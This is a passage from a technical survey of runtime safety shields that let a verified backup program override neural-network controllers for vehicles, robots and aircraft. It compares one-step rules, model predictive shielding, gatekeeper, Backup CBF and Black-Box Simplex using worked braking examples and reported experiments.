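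The set that Aegis computes would be useful at runtime as the invariant in a one-step rule, and that rule would have a proof, at least for the linear model. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) notes that for a linear system with flat-sided limits, this set has flat sides too, so checking whether a state belongs to it takes only a few linear inequalities. Some of the speed in the table therefore comes from replacing degree-four polynomials with linear formulas, and a shield could keep that gain and still use prediction. Shi and colleagues found no safe shield when they tried the one-step method with degree-one polynomials, but a single linear function can describe only one flat side, and this set usually has several.

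### A close action can still be unsafe

The network's action can be unsafe even when it is close to the program's safe action. Suppose the vehicle approaching a wall is exactly 10 m away at 10 m/s and the program brakes at 5 m/s², so the margin is zero. If the network proposes braking at 4.9 m/s² and that action is applied for one step of 0.1 seconds, the margin falls to about −2 cm, and the vehicle will hit the wall at roughly 0.4 m/s even if the program brakes from then on.

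The errors also add up. With λ = 1 m/s², a network that brakes at 4 m/s² throughout never differs from the program's action by more than λ, so the rule never overrides it and the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Any threshold above zero allows a collision from this starting point.

Far from the wall, the same threshold is much too strict. At 500 m, holding a steady speed is harmless, but it differs from full braking by 5 m/s², so the rule overrides it. The vehicle stops 490 m short of the wall and stays there, because any acceleration the network proposes differs from the program's action by more than 5 m/s².

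*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) raised this objection to SafeDAgger, an earlier imitation learning algorithm, several years before Aegis. In imitation learning, a network learns a task by copying an expert controller. SafeDAgger let the network act during training only if its action was close enough to the expert's. *EnsembleDAgger* pointed out that the tolerable difference shrinks as the machine gets closer to danger, so a fixed threshold will be too tight in some states and too loose in others.

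In the pendulum experiment, this rule let the network act in states that were scattered almost haphazardly, including dangerous ones where the two controllers happened to agree. Agreement does not make a shield less safe, since an action identical to the program's is equally safe. The harm comes from allowing the same difference between the two actions in a state where that difference is unsafe.

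Menda and colleagues added a second condition. They trained ten networks on the same data and let their average action through only if the ten also agreed closely with one another. Close agreement suggests that the state resembles those in the training data. They assumed that a careful expert rarely goes near danger, so familiar states should be safer. This worked better in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it can fail when the task leads past dangerous states. Like tuning λ, it does not prove safety.

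### Verifying the program with an error of up to λ

The rule can be proved safe if the designer verifies that the program remains safe with a disturbance of up to λ on its action. Whatever the network does, the actuators receive K + e, where K is the program's action and the error e is never larger than λ. The error is the difference between the two actions when the rule accepts the network's action, and zero when it overrides. The shielded machine therefore behaves exactly like the disturbed program, and the same safety proof applies to both.

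The designer therefore needs a *robust invariant*, which is a set R that contains every initial state and no unsafe state. Whenever s is in R, the next state under K(s) + e must also be in R for every e between −λ and λ. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (2015) gives the general definition for linear systems with any bounded disturbance. The machine starts in R and every step keeps it there, so the shield is safe with any network. The shield still makes no predictions at runtime, because the verifier has already checked every action that the rule could accept.

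Control engineers use the same argument when they replace a slow controller with a fast network. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to imitate a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. They design the original controller to withstand any action error up to a chosen bound, so its guarantee also holds for any controller whose actions differ from the original's by no more than that bound.

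It is difficult to show that the network stays within the bound in every state. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) uses random samples and a statistical inequality. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) computes the exact largest difference between the network and a reference controller. Alsmeier and colleagues combine limits on how quickly both controllers' outputs can change with training data dense enough to leave no large gaps. A shield doesn't need these methods, because its override rule enforces the bound at every step.

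For a linear model, finding R takes only a small change to the calculation that Aegis already performs. Suppose one of the limits is D·s ≤ d, and B describes how strongly the action affects each state variable's rate of change. In one step of length T, the error can push D·s up by at most λT|D·B|. The verifier therefore requires that the program alone would keep D·s at or below

d − λT|D·B|

at the end of the step, and makes a similar allowance for errors that build up over later steps. This is the tightening that *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* applies to spacecraft subject to disturbances.

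As λ grows, R shrinks, and eventually it no longer contains all the initial states. The largest λ for which R still contains them all is the most permissive threshold this method can prove safe. A designer could still tune λ by simulation, but only below that limit.

For the vehicle, λ = 1 m/s² means that the invariant must be based on braking at only 4 m/s². The set becomes d ≥ v²/8, and the distance needed at 10 m/s rises from 10 to 12.5 m. Every action the rule accepts now brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, so it keeps the vehicle in this set. With λ = 2.5 m/s², the distance needed at 10 m/s rises to 20 m. At λ = 5 m/s², no distance is enough because the rule would allow the network not to brake at all.

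### Why the program has to do the network's job

Verification makes the rule safe for the vehicle, but the rule isn't useful because the program always brakes and the rule forces the network to do the same. The vehicle can drive only if the program includes actions other than braking.

Suppose the program holds a speed of 10 m/s by applying an acceleration of 0.5 × (10 − v), and brakes at 5 m/s² only near the wall. With λ = 1 m/s², the network can now choose any cruising speed between 8 and 12 m/s. It cannot go faster because at 12 m/s the program's action is −1 m/s², and the network can add at most 1 m/s² to that. Stopping from 12 m/s at the guaranteed 4 m/s² takes 18 m, so the program has to start braking a little over 19 m from the wall to allow for one last step at cruising speed.

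This shield is safe and usable, but the network can only make small adjustments to what the program would have done. Suppose the network starts braking gently at 2 m/s², 40 m from the wall, to give passengers a smoother stop. The program would still cruise at that point, so the difference between the two actions is too large and the rule overrides the braking. The vehicle stays safe, but the shield has replaced the network's action with a less cautious one. The one-step rule would have allowed the network to brake.

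The comparison suits all eight systems that Shi and colleagues tested, because each task is to hold something steady, such as a pole, a heading or the gaps between cars. Both controllers push the machine back towards the same place, so their actions are usually similar. Zhu and colleagues sought closer agreement by building the program to imitate the network. Shi and colleagues chose not to, because the program might copy unsafe behaviour from the network. They refined the program with the reward function instead.

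The rule works badly with a program that only handles emergencies. For example, the F-16's automatic system rolls the wings level and pulls up, which is rarely what a pilot wants. With a threshold small enough to be safe near the ground, the system would also override most of the pilot's normal maneuvers at higher altitudes.

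## Looking further ahead by simulating the program's takeover

The one-step rule needs an invariant computed before the machine runs. Computing one may be impossible if the machine has many state variables or if nobody knows where the obstacles will be. An alternative is to simulate further ahead from the current state while the machine is running.

### Why a longer horizon is not enough

A rule that simulates the network for N steps and overrides it if the simulated machine enters an unsafe state can act too late. Suppose the vehicle approaches the wall at a steady 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, and N is 5. The simulation covers 5 m, so the rule accepts the network's action until the vehicle is less than 5 m from the wall. Stopping takes 10 m, so even if the program brakes from the first override on, the vehicle hits the wall at more than 7 m/s.

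For this vehicle, it is easy to work out how long the horizon must be. The first override comes at a distance of at least (N − 1)·v·T, because one step earlier the vehicle was at least N·v·T from the wall. This distance must be no less than the stopping distance v²/(2b), which gives

N ≥ 1 + v/(2bT).

N must be 11 at 10 m/s and 21 at 20 m/s. If a designer picks 11 after testing at 10 m/s, the shield fails at 20 m/s. Picking 21 to be safe makes the shield take control 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, twice the distance the program needs.

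Most machines have no such formula. To choose N, the designer would have to know how long the program takes to recover from every state the network might reach, which is about as hard to determine as the invariant. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, identify the underlying problem, which is that a plan can avoid collisions throughout and still end in a state from which no safe continuation exists. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) gives the same warning about planners for urban air traffic.

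In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compute every state that a tenth-scale racing car could reach over a short horizon, allowing for uncertainty. A safety controller takes over if that set touches an obstacle or an opponent's predicted positions. This test covers disturbances that a single simulation would miss, but it rules out collisions only up to the end of the horizon and does not guarantee that the safety controller will have enough room when it takes over.

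A longer simulation therefore helps only if it ends in a state known to be safe. The simplest way to arrange this is to simulate the program's takeover too.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) starts from a small invariant that is easy to find, usually a set of states in which the machine can rest. A quadcopter can hover, a walking robot can stand still, and the vehicle can stop anywhere in front of the wall. At each step, the shield simulates a *backup rollout*, in which the network acts for one step and the program then acts until the machine reaches the small invariant.

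```
shield(s):
  s′ = predicted next state under network(s)
  if recoverable(s′), return network(s)
  otherwise, return program(s)

recoverable(x):
  repeat N times:
    if x is in the small invariant, return true
    if x is unsafe, return false
    x = predicted next state under program(x)
  return false
```

In the earlier example, the vehicle is 11.5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and its network keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². In the first rollout, the vehicle stops just short of the wall, so the shield accepts the action. In the second, the vehicle hits the wall, so the shield brakes instead. The one-step rule made the same decisions using the formula for the margin.

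The safety proof is the same induction as for the one-step rule, with recoverable states in place of the invariant. A state is recoverable if, from it, the program would safely reach the small invariant within the allowed number of steps. The machine starts in the small invariant, and a rollout confirms that each accepted action leads to a recoverable state. When an action is rejected, the program moves the machine one step along a path that was already safe and still leads to the small invariant. A finite check therefore guarantees safety for all time, provided the model is correct.

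Choosing N too small makes this rule too cautious, whereas it makes the naive rule unsafe. With N = 10, the rollout includes only nine steps of braking, which can stop the vehicle from at most 4.5 m/s, so the shield would hold the vehicle to that speed even 500 m from the wall. Returning "false" also errs on the side of caution, so Bastani can let the check do so whenever it runs out of time.

Model predictive shielding applies the one-step rule to a larger invariant, the set of states from which the program safely reaches the small invariant within a fixed time. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) prove in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that this set is itself invariant. The shield checks whether a state belongs to the set by simulating the program instead of evaluating a formula. If the shield simulated no steps, only the small invariant would be left. The rule would then accept only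 actions that lead directly to a resting state, and the vehicle could never move.

The simulation requires up to N model evaluations at every step, but it makes two parts of the preparation easier. A polynomial invariant is valid only for the obstacles given to the solver, while a rollout can use whatever obstacles the sensors detect. The designer also has to verify the program only inside the small invariant. The part of the program that brings the machine there can be anything, even another neural network, because the shield relies on it only when a rollout has shown that it works from that state.

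Bastani tested this on a cart that had to move to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. A resting pole falls at the slightest disturbance, so the small invariant had to be a region around the upright position. Bastani computed this region with the kind of polynomial solver that finds barrier functions, and used a second network, with 200 hidden neurons, to bring the cart back to it. On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the main network was safe even without a shield. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded cart spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded cart was always safe.

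On the shorter runs, the shielded cart did not travel as far as the unshielded one. A cart whose shield used only the small invariant region traveled the least, because it could not leave that region. The proof does not strictly apply to any of these runs, because Bastani verified the region on a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

### gatekeeper: searching for a later takeover

Model predictive shielding always simulates the takeover after a single step. Sometimes the program could not recover at that point but could a few seconds later. For example, suppose the program's manoeuvre is to move to an empty lane, and another car is alongside in the lane between. Changing lanes now would cause a collision, but the vehicle's own lane is clear and it will soon pass the other car. The shield rejects the network's harmless action because the program's manoeuvre would be dangerous.

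*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) makes the time of the takeover a variable. A candidate plan follows the network for a time T_S and the program after that. The plan is *valid* if it avoids every unsafe state and ends in the small invariant. The shield searches for the valid plan with the largest T_S, up to a limit T_H, and commits to it. If a later search finds none, the shield continues with the last plan it committed to, including the scheduled takeover.

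*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proves that gatekeeper accepts the network's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided both methods use the same program, model and small invariant. If model predictive shielding accepts the action in state s, then the plan with T_S = T, which runs the network for one step and then the program, is valid. Gatekeeper also checks this plan, as long as T_H is at least one step. The largest valid T_S is therefore at least T, so gatekeeper lets the network act as well.

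The converse is false, and the vehicle is a counterexample if the network can brake harder than the program. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s, so the program can only just stop it in time. The network would hold that speed for one more step and then brake at 8 m/s². The table shows the margin for a takeover after each of the next three steps, based on the program's braking at 5 m/s².

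| Takeover after | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin (m) | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9.00 | 10.0 | −1.00 | invalid |
| 2 steps | 8.04 | 9.2 | −0.42 | invalid |
| 3 steps | 7.16 | 8.4 | 0.10 | valid |

Model predictive shielding checks only the first row, so it overrides the network. The gatekeeper method finds the takeover in the third row, or a later one, and lets the network continue.

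In the example, the vehicle spends two steps in states from which the program could not stop it, so it is safe only if the hard braking happens. Model predictive shielding does not depend on the network's future behaviour, because the program can always take over after the current step. But gatekeeper must also ensure that the machine carries out the network's part of the plan. The original version does this by tracking the stored plan. The version that Kim and colleagues present instead counts down the approved time and calls the network again at each step, which gives the same guarantee only if the network's later outputs match the simulated ones. A longer plan also depends more heavily on the model, whose errors can accumulate over simulated paths, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out for learned models in *Towards Safe World Models*.

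The proof that gatekeeper is safe is again by induction, and *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) gives a compact version. The first committed plan is valid, and therefore safe for all time. At each later search, the shield either keeps the current plan or replaces it with another valid one, so the machine always has a plan that is safe for all time.

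If the machine discovers its surroundings as it moves, the proof needs one more assumption. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the area known to be safe never shrinks, so later sensor readings cannot invalidate an old plan. An obstacle that appeared in an area already marked as clear would violate this assumption.

The system does not have to be at rest in the small invariant. Agrawal and colleagues simulated a drone that traces the edge of a wildfire. The fire may spread to a spot that is safe now, so hovering there would not work. Their program flies the drone directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread, and the invariant is a set of positions and speeds that moves outwards with time. Cherenson and colleagues simulated an aircraft without satellite navigation, whose uncertainty about its position grows as it flies. Each plan has to end at a visual landmark, where the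 aircraft can determine its position again, before that uncertainty exceeds a limit.

Searching over a single number takes much less computation than optimizing a whole path. In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues found gatekeeper to be about 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control, which does optimize the path. Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much performance the simpler search can lose. They score a plan by how far it deviates from what the supervised controller wanted to do over the next T_H seconds. This deviation is zero before the takeover and can never be negative, so the gap between the chosen plan and the best possible one is at most the chosen plan's deviation after the takeover. The shield can compute this bound while it runs, and if the bound is small, a more thorough search could not have gained much.

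### Backup CBF: adjusting the action

The rules so far choose between two actions. Chen and colleagues describe a method, Backup CBF, that can choose any action in between. CBF stands for control barrier function, which here is positive inside the invariant, the opposite of E. Its value h(s) comes from simulating the program from the current state. It is the smallest clearance from the unsafe set anywhere along that path or, if this is smaller, how far inside the small invariant the path ends. An optimizer then picks the action closest to the network's proposal for which

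dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. (Chen and colleagues allow a more general function of h.) The condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit gets tighter as h approaches zero.

For the vehicle, the smallest clearance along the braking path is the distance left after stopping, so h is simply the margin m. While the vehicle is moving, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

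a ≤ b·(αm/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 11 | 1 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 |

A vehicle that tries to hold its speed begins to brake gently 20 m from the wall, whereas the one-step rule would not intervene until 11 m and would then brake at full strength. The ride is smoother, but the shield intervenes sooner. If α is raised to 10 per second, braking also begins at 11 m.

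The optimizer always has at least one action to choose from, because the program's own action meets the condition. If the program acts, the machine follows the path the shield just simulated, so the smallest clearance ahead does not fall. Chen and colleagues prove this for the general case under a mild assumption about the small invariant.

The method is harder to implement than a yes-or-no test. The shield has to compute derivatives along with the simulated path, because the optimizer uses them to determine how a small change in the current state would alter the whole path. The condition must hold at every moment of the path, but in practice the shield imposes it at a finite number of points.

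### The hallway and the highway

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot must travel along a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway comes through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall, and the program drives the robot there. In the second, a car follows its lane on a five-lane road at 10 m/s. The program changes to an empty lane further over, but to get there the car must cross a lane with a moving vehicle in it. The table gives averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

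| Task | Method | Steps with the action unchanged | Reached the goal | Computation per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 10.33 |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 |
| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 |

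In the hallway, model predictive shielding and Backup CBF sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached. To reach the goal, the robot has to cross a stretch from which it can't get back to the pocket in time, and both methods forbid this because the program couldn't recover from there. But the goal region is also part of the small invariant, so gatekeeper can approve a plan that runs all the way to it. Under gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once, then headed for the goal.

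On the highway, the car's own lane was clear and no intervention was necessary. The other two methods still changed lanes because they tested whether the program's manoeuvre would be safe.

gatekeeper's search makes it slower than model predictive shielding, but the difference depends on the situation. It tries the longest plan first and stops at the first valid one. On the highway, the longest plan was usually valid, so the search took only about a millisecond more. In the hallway, it had to try many plans. Since these simulations are independent of one another, Kim and colleagues also ran them in parallel, which cut the average to 1.30 ms in the hallway and 2.97 ms on the highway without changing the robot's or the car's behaviour.

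The results show that the choice of method can determine whether a task succeeds, but they do not show how often this happens. There were only five trials per task, and both tasks contain the situation gatekeeper was designed for, in which the program can recover later but not now. Panagou, who co-wrote the paper, also co-developed gatekeeper. The supervised controllers were conventional, not neural networks, although none of the three methods depends on how the controller works inside. The percentages also put Backup CBF at a disadvantage, because a slight adjustment of the action counts the same as a complete replacement.

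gatekeeper's advantage also depends on its settings. Kim and colleagues warn that with a short T_H, or with few takeover times to choose from, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A long T_H in turn requires a prediction of where the obstacles will be. In the hallway, the approved stretches of control averaged 6 seconds, and the simulated takeover lasted another 12.

### Planning the recovery with the task in view

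The robot in the hallway kept returning to the pocket because the program was designed only to reach safety. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the test of model predictive shielding but replaces the action that follows a rejection. A planner searches for the sequence of n actions that makes the most progress on the task while passing only through states from which the program could still recover. The shield carries out the first action and repeats the whole procedure at the next step. If the planner finds no such sequence, the program acts as usual. The safety proof carries over because the planned action, like an accepted one, leads to a recoverable state.

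The planner scores a sequence by the reward it would collect over the n steps, plus an estimate of the reward after that. The estimate comes from the network, which learns to predict long-term reward during training. Without the estimate, the planner could steer around an obstacle into a dead end just beyond its horizon. The network also trains on the planner's actions, so it learns to avoid obstacles without stopping.

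Planning can help only if there is more than one safe way to continue. When the vehicle has 9 cm of margin in front of a wall, every safe action is close to full braking, so a planner has almost nothing to choose from. If the vehicle could steer around an obstacle, the planner might find that route, while the plain program would stop.

Banerjee and colleagues define *recovery regret* as the future reward that the shield loses, on average, through its choice of action in the states where it overrides the network. They prove that, with unlimited search, their method's regret is at most proportional to γⁿ, where γ < 1 is the factor that discounts a reward for each step of delay. This bound is weak for short plans, so the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments. Those experiments used n = 5, and γ⁵ is still about 0.95 when γ = 0.99, the value Bastani used for training.

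The experiments covered thirteen simulated tasks. In the five with fixed surroundings, neither version of the shield intervened after training. In the eight with moving obstacles, the planning version intervened an average of 21 times per episode and the plain version 90 times. (The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, but its figures for the eight tasks average 21.3 and 90.4, which fits the 76% reduction it reports elsewhere.) In the hardest task, the robot had to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls around the goal. The plain program kept pushing the robot back from the first opening, and in most runs it never got through.

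Each version trained its own network, so the reduction comes from both better recoveries and a network that learned to need fewer of them. With plain shielding, the number of interventions often rose during training because the network learned to head straight for the goal and was repeatedly blocked.

The planner took 0.4 seconds on average each time the shield intervened, which is four time steps for the vehicle in the running example. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimized Python on a single processor core and expect faster code to cut this time considerably. Their method also assumes an exact model without random disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the plain version to machines with such disturbances, and Banerjee and colleagues believe their method could be extended the same way.

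### Black-Box Simplex: checking whole command sequences

All these methods need a program verified at least inside the small invariant. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement too. In this design, the program can be wrong, and a checker catches its mistakes during operation.

The checker always keeps a stored sequence of commands that it has already verified. Each step works as follows:

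1. The network proposes a command.
2. The program produces a sequence that starts with that command and continues with its own plan for reaching safety.
3. The checker simulates the sequence. If it is safe for all time, it replaces the stored one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the checker keeps the rest.

If the new sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, step 4 uses the next command from the old sequence. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the network and the program produce, as long as the checker is correct and has a safe sequence at the start. They also prove that the network keeps full control under ideal conditions, where all its commands are recoverable, the program always finds a safe sequence if one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence.

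The checker must still show that the machine will stay safe after the last command, which repeats forever. This safety argument replaces the small invariant and must be specific to the machine. In a study with robots moving in a two-dimensional plane, the last command is zero acceleration, so each robot continues in a straight line. The checker accepts the sequence only if those lines never cross.

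Seven robots started on a circle, and each had to reach the opposite side. Both controllers were optimizers, and Mehmood and colleagues stopped some of the optimizations early to provoke errors. At step 11, the program produced a sequence in which two robots' paths crossed. The checker rejected it and safely steered the robots with the stored sequence. In a harder test with twelve robots, the checker rejected ten sequences. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7.

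The second study simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. It reversed the usual roles, with a supervised controller that flew each aircraft straight towards its target and a program made of neural networks. The networks approximate a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was designed mainly for two aircraft. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet and accepted a sequence only if it ended with all aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds.

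With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while the checker kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, the networks alone safely kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, but sent them on wide detours. Under the checker, the paths were much straighter and the smallest separation was 1,600 feet. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, while the checker kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Without being programmed to do so, the aircraft ended up circling as if at a roundabout.

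The fifteen aircraft together have 240 state variables, far more than any polynomial invariant in the earlier experiments could handle. Checking one path is still possible at that size, but it takes time. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating all fifteen in turn would be less than four times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight.

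A stored sequence also cannot respond to what happens as it runs, as a program can, because its commands are fixed in advance. If a gust pushes a robot off course, the remaining commands do nothing to bring it back. To allow for this, Mehmood and colleagues had the checker compute every position the seven robots might reach, given sensor errors or disturbances at each step, which took about 2 ms. With sensor errors, the possible positions spread out as the sequence went on, because a small error in speed causes a growing error in position.

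## Returning control to the network without rapid switching

An override lasts one step, after which the shield must select the controller that acts next. The safety proof doesn't determine which one to select, because the program can keep the machine safe for as long as it stays in control. Designers have handled this choice in three ways.

Phan and colleagues point out that early versions of Simplex disabled the supervised controller after its first unrecoverable action, leaving the program in control until someone manually re-enabled the controller. That suits a new software version with a bug, because an engineer should look at it before it runs again. It is a poor fit for a network that is usually right, since one rejected action in an hour of good driving would leave the vehicle parked until someone restarted it.

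The one-step rule, at the other extreme, has no memory, so the network acts again as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

Between these extremes, a shield can track which controller is active and give control back to the network only when a *return condition* holds. To prevent *chattering*, the rapid alternation of control between network and program, this condition is stricter than the test that lets the network stay in control.

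### Chattering at a speed limit

Suppose the vehicle must never exceed 20 m/s. The program brakes at 5 m/s², so the speeds up to 20 m/s form an invariant. The network keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². In a step of 0.1 seconds, the program lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s. The network would raise it by 0.2 m/s, so the one-step rule accepts the network's action at 19.8 m/s or below. The table starts at 20 m/s and compares this rule with one that, after an override, returns control only at 19 m/s or below.

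| Step | Speed, one-step rule (m/s) | In control | Speed, return at 19 m/s (m/s) | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | program | 20.0 | program |
| 2 | 19.5 | network | 19.5 | program |
| 3 | 19.7 | network | 19.0 | network |
| 4 | 19.9 | program | 19.2 | network |
| 5 | 19.4 | network | 19.4 | network |
| 6 | 19.6 | network | 19.6 | network |
| 7 | 19.8 | network | 19.8 | network |

After step 7, both vehicles are back at 20 m/s and the cycle repeats. The one-step rule produces two separate overrides in every seven steps, so control switches four times in 0.7 seconds, and acceleration jumps by 7 m/s² at each switch. With the stricter return condition, the two overrides are consecutive and control switches only twice, but average speed drops from 19.7 to 19.5 m/s.

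The program acts on two steps in seven under both rules, whatever the return speed. Over a full cycle, the speed gained under the network must equal the speed lost under the program, and five gains of 0.2 m/s balance two losses of 0.5 m/s. Returning control at 15 m/s would give ten overrides followed by 25 steps of acceleration, the same share. Control would then switch only twice in 3.5 seconds, but the average speed would fall to 17.5 m/s.

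That holds for a network that keeps making bad proposals. If the network instead made one bad proposal at 20 m/s and then proposed holding speed, the one-step rule would override it once, while the stricter rule would override it twice, the second time unnecessarily.

The vehicle never exceeds 20 m/s under either rule, so chattering does not contradict the safety proof, but it may undermine the proof's assumptions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, note that the guarantee depends on a model and a bound on its error. Engineers usually fit both to ordinary commands, and rapidly alternating commands may cause behavior the model does not cover. Jäger and colleagues (2026) add that chattering wears out actuators.

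### What override counts reveal

Zhu and colleagues used the rule without memory in their experiments, and on two of their systems the program had to act far more often than the network would have failed. In a platoon of eight cars that must keep a safe distance apart, the network alone failed in 40 of 1,000 runs, while the shield overrode the network 1,080 times, or 27 times for every failure. Zhu and colleagues found that the network repeated its unsafe action on the step right after each correction, so the shield had to override it several times in a row to bring the cars to a state that the network could handle.

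The program kept control throughout each such series, so this is not quite chattering. A return condition would have changed little, because the one-step rule already kept the network from regaining control. The platoon does show that correcting an action does not correct the network, which will propose a similar action in a similar state.

The system with 18 variables, an oscillator followed by a filter that smooths its signal, comes closer to showing rapid switching. Its network failed in 371 runs, and under its control the system often moved back and forth across the safety boundary. The shield overrode the network 93,703 times, which is 1.9% of all steps, or about 250 overrides for each run in which the network alone failed. About three quarters of the overrides prevented an unsafe action. Zhu and colleagues did not count how often control switched between the network and the shield,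 and the number of overrides is not enough to work it out. In the speed-limit example, the rule that switches rapidly has the same number of overrides as the rule that does not.

### The Neural Simplex Architecture as a two-state machine

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds the missing memory. It stores a single value, the mode, which says which controller is in control and which may change once per step:

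```
at the start, mode = network
at each step, in state s:
  if mode = network and unrecoverable(s, network(s)):
      mode = program
  else if mode = program and return_condition(s):
      mode = network
  send the action of the controller that mode names
```

The forward test unrecoverable(s, a) is true if action a might take the machine out of the recoverable set within one step. Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the network.

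With the first, the shield simulates the network alone from the current state for T steps and returns control if none of the network's actions along the way would trigger an override. In symbols, s₀ is the current state, each later state sⱼ₊₁ is the predicted result of the network acting in sⱼ, and control returns if

unrecoverable(sⱼ, network(sⱼ)) is false for every j from 0 to T.

For the vehicle at the speed limit, T = 4 means that five accelerations in a row must pass the test, so control returns at 19 m/s. With T = 10, it returns at 17.8 m/s. These thresholds apply only while the network keeps proposing to accelerate. If it proposes to hold speed after the first override, the simulation passes the test and control returns at once, which avoids the unnecessary second override.

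The second condition needs no simulation. Control returns if the current state is farther than ε from every state in which the network would trigger an override:

inf { d(s, s′) : unrecoverable(s′, network(s′)) } > ε

where d measures the distance between two states and inf, the infimum, picks out the shortest such distance. The formula in the paper has a supremum instead, which would pick out the longest. That must be a slip, because the accompanying text asks for a state "sufficiently far" from the switching boundary. With the supremum, a vehicle right at the boundary would qualify as long as some other triggering state was a long way off. With the infimum, a vehicle at speed v is 19.8 − v from the boundary, and setting ε just below 0.8 m/s returns control at 19 m/s.

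### When the return condition cannot affect safety

Phan and colleagues emphasize that the choice of return condition does not affect safety. This depends on their earlier requirement that no action may be unrecoverable wherever the return condition holds. The requirement is needed because, on the step that returns control, the shield sends the network's action without running the forward test on it. If the return condition were only that the speed is below 20 m/s, the network would regain control at 19.9 m/s, accelerate untested and break the limit.

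Their simulated return condition does not meet the requirement as written, since it checks only the network's own action and not every possible one. Checking that one action is still enough for safety if the network always gives the same output for the same state, because the shield then sends the action that was checked. It is not enough for a network with random outputs, which may choose a different action from the one checked.

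There is a simpler way to remove the problem, which is to run the forward test on every network action, including the first one after an override. The induction for the one-step rule then applies unchanged, and the return condition only decides when the network is allowed to try. It could be a timer, a button or the toss of a coin, and the machine would stay safe. A condition that always holds gives the one-step rule, and one that never holds gives classic Simplex. (gatekeeper gets by without any return condition, because its stored plan remains valid until another valid plan replaces it.)

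A poor return condition can still leave the machine stuck. The vehicle that braked to a stop 9 cm from the wall is safe, but a network that keeps outputting forward commands will never pass a ten-step simulation, and more braking won't move the vehicle farther from the wall. The program therefore has to keep the machine safe and also bring it to a state where the return condition holds.

### The rover, the pancreas and retraining

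In a simulation by Phan and colleagues, a rover with 32 distance sensors must reach a target among twelve round obstacles. A program brakes the rover to a stop, picks a safe direction at random, then turns and drives it that way until the condition for returning control to the network holds. If the forward test fails before then, the program starts again with braking.

The override rule requires that after the network's next action the rover could still stop at least 20 cm from any obstacle, plus an extra centimetre for parts of obstacles that lie between two sensor beams. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 20 cm to brake, so the rule overrides the network when the nearest obstacle is less than 49 cm away. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away, which adds 32 cm, or four steps of travel at top speed. After those four steps the obstacle is still at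 least 49 cm away, so the rule allows a fifth, and the network can act for at least half a second before the next override. The return condition assumes top speed whatever the actual speed, so it satisfies the strict version of the safety requirement.

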